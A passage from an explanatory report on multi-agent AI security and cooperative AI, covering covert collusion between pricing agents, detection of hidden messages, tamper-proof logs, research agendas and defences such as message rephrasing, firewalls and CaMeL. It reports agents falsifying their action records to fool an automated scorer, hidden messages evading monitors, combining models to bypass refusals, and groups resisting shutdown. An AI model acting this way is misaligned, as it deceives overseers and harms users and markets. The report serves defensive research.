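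Hiding the messages also raises the necessary sanction. In the quantity game, if secrecy cut the chance of detection from 25% to 5%, the sanction would have to rise from 400 to 2,000.

Monitoring every message produces many false alarms because hidden signals are rare. Suppose a market carries a million messages a day, of which 100 contain a signal. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 would be correct. An operator could instead rephrase all messages, which may destroy a signal without the need to find it but could also distort legitimate messages.

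Reading the agents' reasoning may become less useful. Nolan reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour. Tran and Yu force one seller to cut its price and observe how the other responds. Because this test relies on prices rather than written reasoning, it could reveal punishment even if the agents had arranged it in secret.

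### Market rules need records that agents cannot alter

Reputation, deposits and sanctions all require reliable evidence of what an agent did. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data that attacked Hugging Face expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the records evaluated contained falsified entries. The falsifications were small, and by 13 July the agents had not found a way to rewrite earlier entries.

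The agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would read the records to judge whether they had completed their tasks honestly. An AI judge that decides whether to return a deposit would rely on records in much the same way. If an agent could alter its own log, a dishonest deployer could recover the $1,200 deposit in the earlier example, and if it could alter an honest competitor's log, it could make that competitor forfeit a deposit.

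Reputation systems can also fail in simpler ways. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that on Moltbook an agent's karma, the site's reputation score, had little connection to the quality of its posts, and that downvotes largely did not work. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified two apparent spam campaigns there that together produced 7,179 posts on 31 January, shortly before the site introduced a check to verify agents. Such a check makes it harder to flood a site with posts, but it does not stop one owner from using many names, as in false-name bidding, unless it also ties accounts to owners.

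Even a reliable identity can mislead if an attacker takes over the agent behind it. A hijacked selling agent with 500 completed sales keeps its good reputation, and the penalty for any fraud falls on its deployer. Holding the deployer responsible would encourage better security, but a market operator should be able to distinguish a careless deployer from one that had every required control in place, which requires the results of a security audit.

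The safest arrangement is to store records where the agent cannot change them. When a traveller's agent books a room, the traveller, the hotel and the booking site could each keep a signed copy of the terms. The traveller and the hotel have opposing interests, so neither would help the other falsify the price. Two colluding hotels would not have opposing interests, so a competition authority would have to compare their records with the booking site's copy and make sure that the site could not rewrite it either.

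## Research programmes that join cooperative AI and multi-agent security

Booking records that no agent can rewrite help engineers investigate break-ins and help market operators decide who forfeits a deposit. Two research fields work on such tools. Cooperative AI draws on game theory and social science to study how AI systems can reach good joint outcomes, while multi-agent security deals with threats that arise from interactions between AI systems. Several programmes since 2025 have drawn on both. These programmes share people, funders and ideas, but their results have hardly begun to appear in standards or market rules.

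### How the two fields differ

| | Cooperative AI | Multi-agent security |
|---|---|---|
| What it studies | Why agents miss outcomes that would be better for all of them, or cooperate when they should compete | Threats that arise or grow when agents interact |
| Whether it assumes an adversary | Usually not: agents have different interests, but none has to intend harm | Usually, although it also covers harm that emerges without an attacker |
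| Methods | Game theory, simulations, training agents together | Threat modelling, test attacks, cryptography, monitoring |
| Measure of success | How well the group does and whether cooperation lasts | How much harm an attacker can do, and what the defence costs in performance |
| Typical remedies | Incentives, norms, believable promises, institutions | Secure protocols, isolation, tamper-evident logs, tracing |

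Two systems can rank differently under these measures of success. Suppose booking system A saves travellers $10 per booking, but a successful attack costs the victim $1,000. System B's extra checks reduce the saving to $9 but limit the loss from a successful attack to $50. If attackers succeed against a share *q* of bookings, A is worth 10 − 1,000*q* dollars per booking and B is worth 9 − 50*q*. A is better as long as attackers succeed against fewer than one booking in 950.

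A researcher who tested both systems with ordinary self-interested agents would see no attacks and prefer A. A security researcher would object that *q* is not fixed, because attackers choose their targets and there is more to steal in A.

### The research directions of cooperative AI

Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy of failures and risk factors covers both cooperative AI and multi-agent security, and they group their recommendations under evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. Developers currently test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will interact, so Hammond and colleagues want tests of how well models cooperate and whether groups of them collude, manipulate others or override safeguards. They also call for open-ended simulations and for studies of how closely these match real deployments.

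One mitigation that Hammond and colleagues propose is peer incentivisation, in which agents reward or penalise one another. In the hotel example, an agent could offer $5 to anyone who gives up a spare room. A traveller who values the spare room at $3 would accept and be $2 better off. But such offers give agents a reason to hold rooms they never wanted and wait to be paid. Hammond and colleagues include extortion among the risks they identify, and preventing it here would probably require a limit on holds and a way to tell who owns each agent.

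Other proposed mitigations include secure protocols and making agents transparent enough for others to predict what they will do. Hammond and colleagues' suggestions for collaboration include learning from financial regulation and working out who is legally liable when no single system caused the harm.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published their report, also funds research. Its 2026 priorities include agent networks, testbeds, agent infrastructure, and the oversight and control of groups of agents.

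The Cooperative AI Foundation wants researchers to predict how a network of agents will behave from the properties of the agents and the links between them. It is interested in phase transitions, where a small change in the population produces a very different result, as happens near the threshold at which attacks start to spread.

The Foundation also seeks a workable definition of a "collective agent", a group with coherent goals or capabilities that its members lack. Existing definitions tend to require more observations and experiments than are feasible, or rely on abstractions that are hard to apply to real systems. The Foundation would also fund tests for specific dangers, such as groups of agents that resist shutdown or accumulate resources. These tests could help fill the gap in evidence on emergent agency.

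### Why testbeds hold the work back

A testbed is a controlled environment for running and comparing experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* describes the need for realistic and reproducible testbeds as a bottleneck for work on agents that serve different people. Testbeds should also be safe, large enough, and faithful to how the best current agents behave, and researchers should be able to say when a result would hold outside them.

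Existing experiments show how hard it is to meet all these requirements at once. Kohli could simulate a market with many investment agents because the agents followed fixed formulas. The Microsoft marketplace used real language models but had at most 400 participants. Results can also depend on the scaffold, as they did in *When Guardrails Look Effective*. Safety is also a practical concern, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were meant to be isolated.

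The Foundation suggests using smaller models, trained to imitate the most advanced ones, to make large simulations affordable. This could work for simulating routine purchases but is riskier for studying attacks, because a small model might imitate a larger one's shopping behaviour without acquiring its resistance to malicious instructions.

A separate funding page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Security*, covers weaknesses that single agents do not have, combinations of models that get around safeguards, and whether cooperation survives a few malicious participants. The Foundation is unlikely to fund projects with significant commercial value because it expects companies to pay for them. This division makes sense if the Foundation's money goes to research that mainly protects people outside those companies.

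### The agenda for multi-agent security

In May 2025, Schroeder de Witt argued in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that existing fields each covered only part of the problem. For example, AI security researchers concentrated on attacks against single models, while mechanism designers mostly studied incentives in static settings. The paper defines the new field of multi-agent security broadly enough to include incentive design.

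A much longer revision followed in April 2026. It describes ten kinds of threat:

- Agents leak private information, or pass on false information.
- Agents collude or smuggle out data through hidden messages.
- Some agents exploit others, for instance by sharing the benefits of joint work without contributing.
- Many agents attack one target together.
- An attacker combines models that are each safe alone.
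- Agents deceive or disable the systems that oversee them.
- A local failure or attack cascades through a network.
- Agents with partly conflicting goals harm one another or a shared resource.
- Attackers exploit robots and other physical devices.
- Groups of agents manipulate people, for example by appearing to agree independently.

The evidence for these threats varies. For combined models, Schroeder de Witt cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus handled the difficult parts of a task and a less restricted Llama 2 model handled the parts Claude would refuse. Together they produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with under 3% for either model alone. The evidence for the threat to robot fleets, where one compromised machine could corrupt a shared map, relies more on extrapolation from attacks on single machines.

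The revision adds physical attacks as a threat. The 2025 version treated stealth and harm that emerges without an attacker as separate threats, but the revision treats them as difficulties that affect every kind of threat. It also adds a governance section and eight dimensions along which attacks differ. The table applies these dimensions to two cases discussed earlier.

| Dimension | Two hotels' agents keep prices high without an agreement | A malicious instruction spreads between assistants |
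|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Visible only by comparing prices, costs and demand | Often visible in the text agents pass on |
| Locality | Involves both hotels | Starts with one agent and may reach many |
| Cascading | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Multi-step composition | Yes, through price changes that are each permitted | Sometimes |
| Time horizon | Many rounds of pricing | Minutes to weeks |
| Attributability | The hotels are known, but an agreement is hard to prove | Difficult after several steps |
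| Directness | Emerges without an attacker | Begins with an attacker |
| Reversibility | A court could award compensation if the conduct were illegal | Nobody can recall leaked data |

The dimensions are more useful than the list of threats for choosing a defence. A filter on each hotel's messages would do nothing about the high prices, because there may be no messages to filter. Either a filter or rapid disconnection could work against the malicious instruction, but only before the agent leaks anything.

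### What security costs in performance

Rephrasing messages, a defence suggested earlier against spreading attacks and hidden signals, can have drawbacks. Schroeder de Witt reports a test of this defence in ChatDev, where several agents write software together. The agents tried to build each of five simple programs, mostly games, ten times.

| | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
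| No rephrasing | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Rephrasing each message alone | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Rephrasing with the context in view | 3 | 14 | 33 |

Rephrasing cut full successes from 30% to 8% or less, and some capacity for hidden messages remained. Software depends on exact details, so the loss might be smaller for simple hotel bookings.

Other defences reduce cooperation much less. Peigné and colleagues simulated a chemical laboratory with seven agents, in which one compromised agent could spread malicious instructions to the others and cause an explosion. They gave each agent a false memory of having safely refused such an instruction. This "vaccine" raised the share of runs without an explosion from 76.7% to 83.3%, or to 90% if the memory also included warning other agents. The agents accepted unusual but harmless requests about 87% of the time with or without the vaccine.

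A 10% explosion rate would still be unacceptable in a real laboratory, but stricter designs do better in some settings. Abdelnabi and colleagues built firewalls for travel-planning agents. The firewalls convert outside requests into a fixed format, withhold unnecessary personal data and check each proposed action. They cut the rate of private data leaks from 70% to under 2%, and the rate of attacks that deleted calendar entries from 45% to zero, while the assistant could still complete complex plans.

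CaMeL, a defence for single agents, separates planning from reading. One model makes a plan from the user's request, and another reads untrusted text but has no access to tools. Ordinary software then checks each action against security rules. CaMeL stopped nearly all malicious instructions in a standard test with little loss of performance. It is still unclear how to extend CaMeL to groups of agents, where one agent's plan often has to depend on what another has written.

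Security measures can also conflict with one another. Many proposals for agent identity rely on public-key infrastructure, which lets an agent verify another's signature and send it encrypted messages. Security standards and market rules both need this infrastructure, but Schroeder de Witt points out that colluding agents could use it to confirm that a hidden message came from an accomplice. Withholding it would probably achieve little, because Vaikuntanathan and Zamir described a method in 2026 that lets agents agree on secret keys covertly without it.

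Some hidden messages are undetectable even in theory if the agents share a secret key. The revised agenda therefore includes research on limits to permissions, resources and shared environments that cap the damage whether or not anyone detects an attack. An agent that can spend only $250 a day can lose no more than that each day, whatever it has secretly arranged. A thousand such agents can still lose $250,000 a day, so somebody also has to set a limit for the group. Such a limit is hard to classify as either a security control or a market rule.

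### Problems the agenda leaves open

Under MCP, a tool's provider can change what the tool does after an agent has started to trust it, so an assessor who approved the tool in March may know little about it in June. A2A has a similar weakness, because agents tend to trust the cards in which other agents describe their skills, and an attacker can hide instructions there. Digital signatures help only partly, because they verify who supplied a piece of data and whether it has changed, but not whether it was true.

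How to assign responsibility is also unsolved. Suppose two hotels' agents together cost guests $700 a night, and either hotel could eliminate the whole loss by competing. Holding each hotel responsible for the harm its removal would prevent assigns $700 to each, or $1,400 in total, twice the actual loss. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, instead averages what each participant adds to the loss over every order in which they could join. Each hotel adds nothing if it joins first and $700 if it joins second, so each is responsible for $350.

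This calculation requires knowing what would have happened without each participant. It also assumes participants are honest about what they did. Schroeder de Witt warns that malicious agents can hide their contributions, and proposes combining such methods with signed records and traceable identities.

Most security benchmarks were designed for single agents. If a group of agents scores well on one, its members might coordinate well, or one capable model might have done all the work. Useful tests would give agents different information so that they have to cooperate, and would let attackers and defenders adapt to each other over time.

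The revision's governance section treats security as partly a public good, in which companies tend to underinvest. It also warns that the least secure participant may determine how safe everyone is, in which case regulating only the largest companies would not be enough. This is true of a poisoned tool that thousands of agents share, but less true of attacks that spread from agent to agent, which can die out even if some deployers remain unprotected.

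### ARIA's public arena

The largest attempt to turn these ideas into working tools comes from ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes a programme that would let agents find one another, negotiate and check that agreements are kept. ARIA published the first version in November 2025 and the second on 10 February 2026, alongside the programme's first call for proposals.

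The programme has three tracks. The first funds open-source tools, mainly for negotiation and secure protocol design. The second funds fundamental research, including mathematical definitions of security for AI agents. The third is a public arena with multi-million-pound prize funds, where teams from any country can enter agents. Each agent receives a task and a security policy, such as not disclosing certain data, and ARIA scores how well it completes the task and follows the policy. Other teams can enter agents whose only aim is to make competitors break their policies. ARIA plans quarterly rewards and a grand prize each season.

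This scoring addresses the trade-off between security and performance, because an agent that refuses every request would be secure but would fail its task. But it could miss harm to outsiders. If two hotels' pricing agents both had to maximise profit and keep their costs secret, they could settle on an inflated price of $200 a night and still score perfectly. To detect this harm, the organisers would have to include guests in the challenge or score the effect on prices.

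One of ARIA's examples is an incentive scheme. A delivery vehicle's agent would pay residents' agents for the pollution it causes in their street, even if the harm to each person was worth only £0.02. Suppose there are 200 residents, so the total harm is £4, and using the street is worth £5 to the delivery company. The vehicle should go ahead. But if each resident's agent claims £0.03 in the hope of a larger payment, the total is £6 and the vehicle stays away. Secure messages would not prevent these inflated claims, and honest claims would not stop one resident from posing as ten.

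Despite such examples, in the second version ARIA removed "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar of the research track and added work on agents that design their own security protocols. Some game theory remains, including research on credible commitments, which let an agent bind itself to a future action in a way that others can verify. They could help travellers' agents agree to release spare rooms together.

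They could also make cartels more stable. In the quantity game described earlier, if both agents could irrevocably commit to making 30 units, neither could cheat, and the cartel would no longer need the threat of retaliation. ARIA acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography could help them form cartels against people. The arena would be a natural place to test for this.

### A map drawn mainly by security specialists

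*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, June 2025) lists practical projects in three areas: protecting agents from attack, protecting what users entrust to them, and protecting others from malicious agents. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, the research organisation RAND and the funder Schmidt Sciences, which together held a workshop with researchers from industry and universities.

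The map's projects include an inventory of each agent's components, better tracking of versions and identities, reputation scores, and methods for detecting collusion. Each project has a label showing whether it mainly needs research, engineering or communication, or is still an open problem. This makes the map easier to act on than a list of threats. But an authorised, uncompromised agent that holds five hotel rooms would not clearly belong in any of the map's three parts.

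In the map, Nichols and colleagues also cite a survey of 4,000 IT companies to show how far practice lags behind standards. Only 18% had adopted every element of zero trust, a well-known approach in which systems verify each request even if it comes from inside the company. The figure does not explain why the other companies had not done so, but publishing a standard was evidently not enough.

### The 2026 governance memo

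The most balanced programme is also the least technical. At a conference in Paris in 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, held a workshop on governing interacting agents. The foundation's 2 September announcement, *New Memo*, presents the result as five areas for action.

| Area | What the memo proposes | Security measure or incentive? |
|---|---|---|
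| Identify | Standard agent IDs, model registries and ways to trace actions | Both: IDs support access controls, and also let an authority hold a deployer accountable |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents interact, including conflict, collusion and adversarial influence | Both: the tests cover attacks as well as harmful incentives |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Mainly security, although a market-wide halt would be a market rule |
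| Report | Ways to report incidents before they become wider failures | Security, unless reporting also affects liability or insurance |
| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and purchasing standards | Incentives |

The first four areas mostly produce information or limit damage. The fifth gives companies a reason to act, and its tools could also support the other four. For example, a government could refuse to buy agents that lack a standard ID, or an insurer could charge more to deployers that do not report incidents.

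The five areas do not determine how large an incentive should be. To offer lower premiums to deployers that test their agents, an insurer would need to know how much the tests reduce expected losses, and the testbeds that could measure this are still at an early stage. The workshop drew on governance, policy, industry, ethics and law, so the next step would probably benefit from more security engineers and economists.

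### Shared people and separate testbeds

The two fields have strong personal links. Schroeder de Witt co-wrote the 44-author report by Hammond and colleagues, and worked with Hammond on *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier co-wrote both the report and *Distributional AGI Safety*, which argues for market design. Joel Leibo also co-wrote the report and contributed to the 2026 memo. ARIA thanks Hammond for help with its programme, and Nichols and colleagues thank Schroeder de Witt.

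Funding also overlaps. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges support from both the Cooperative AI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. These links help ideas move between the fields, but they also make agreement between the documents weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the programmes consulted the same few people.

At least one finding has passed between the two fields. The revised security agenda calls the *Institutional AI* experiment the strongest empirical case for enforcing rules while agents run, instead of just telling agents what not to do. But its conclusion that prohibitions do not constrain agents under pressure to optimise is too strong, given the contrary results from Garra and from Keppo and colleagues.

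Progress on common testbeds is slower. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants a shared testbed for observing large populations of agents over long periods, ARIA wants one for competitions, and Nichols and colleagues, in their 2025 map, want one for comparing security methods side by side. Some research already draws on both fields, though they don't yet share a benchmark. *Colosseum* (2026), on auditing collusion among cooperating agents, cites Hammond and colleagues as well as Terrarium, a testbed for safety, privacy and security studies.

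There is even less evidence that these programmes have influenced standards. According to Schroeder de Witt, Singapore's voluntary framework, published in January 2026, was the first governance framework designed specifically for agentic AI and the only one to acknowledge risks from coordination between agents. It recognises the problem but does not adopt a tested remedy. NIST's controls for multi-agent systems are still only a proposed use case, and the additions that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt suggested for OWASP's guide are research proposals.

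Market rules are no further along. The sanctions in *Institutional AI* and the trading limits in Kohli's study exist only in simulations, and the Bank of England has not decided on a halt for AI agents. This is unsurprising because most of these programmes are less than two years old, but it means the case for joining the fields rests on what they could achieve.

### Whether the combined field has a threat model and an owner

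A security specialist might object that the combined field is too vague to be useful. Security work normally begins with a threat model, which states who might cause harm, what they can do and what they want. In a hotel cartel, the firms that would install the controls also benefit from the cartel. In a sell-off, there may be no adversary at all. If every bad outcome counts as a security threat, engineers cannot tell when they have finished, and a company could pass many tests without reducing any particular risk.

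The best reply is to start with the harm and what the agents can do, without assuming that anyone is malicious. A tester could ask how far 1,000 agents with given trading limits could push down a price within an hour. The answer would be useful whether the agents had been hacked, had copied one another or had followed the same risk rule. The agenda takes this approach in its search for limits that don't depend on detection.

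This approach works less well for prices. A tester can define a data leak precisely, but to call a price of $200 a night harmful, someone has to estimate what the hotels would charge if they competed. Economists can make that estimate, but it will be more open to dispute than a failed login test. The combined field therefore needs a separate threat model for each kind of harm, and some of these models will depend on economic judgement.

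Ownership is harder to settle. Schroeder de Witt observes that no developer, deployer or regulator sees enough of the whole system. A central registry could combine the information, but its operator might gain power over who can enter the market. A decentralised system would avoid that danger but might never attract its first users, because an identity system is of little use until many have joined.

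Supporters of joint research can reply that epidemiology has no owner either, but the hospitals, water companies and governments that use its findings each have a duty or a reason to act on them. Often nobody has such a duty or reason when the harm arises between agents. ARIA, for example, hopes that industry partners will keep its arena going after the programme ends. Companies may well pay for tests that make their own agents harder to attack, but they have less reason to pay for one that shows their agents are overcharging customers.
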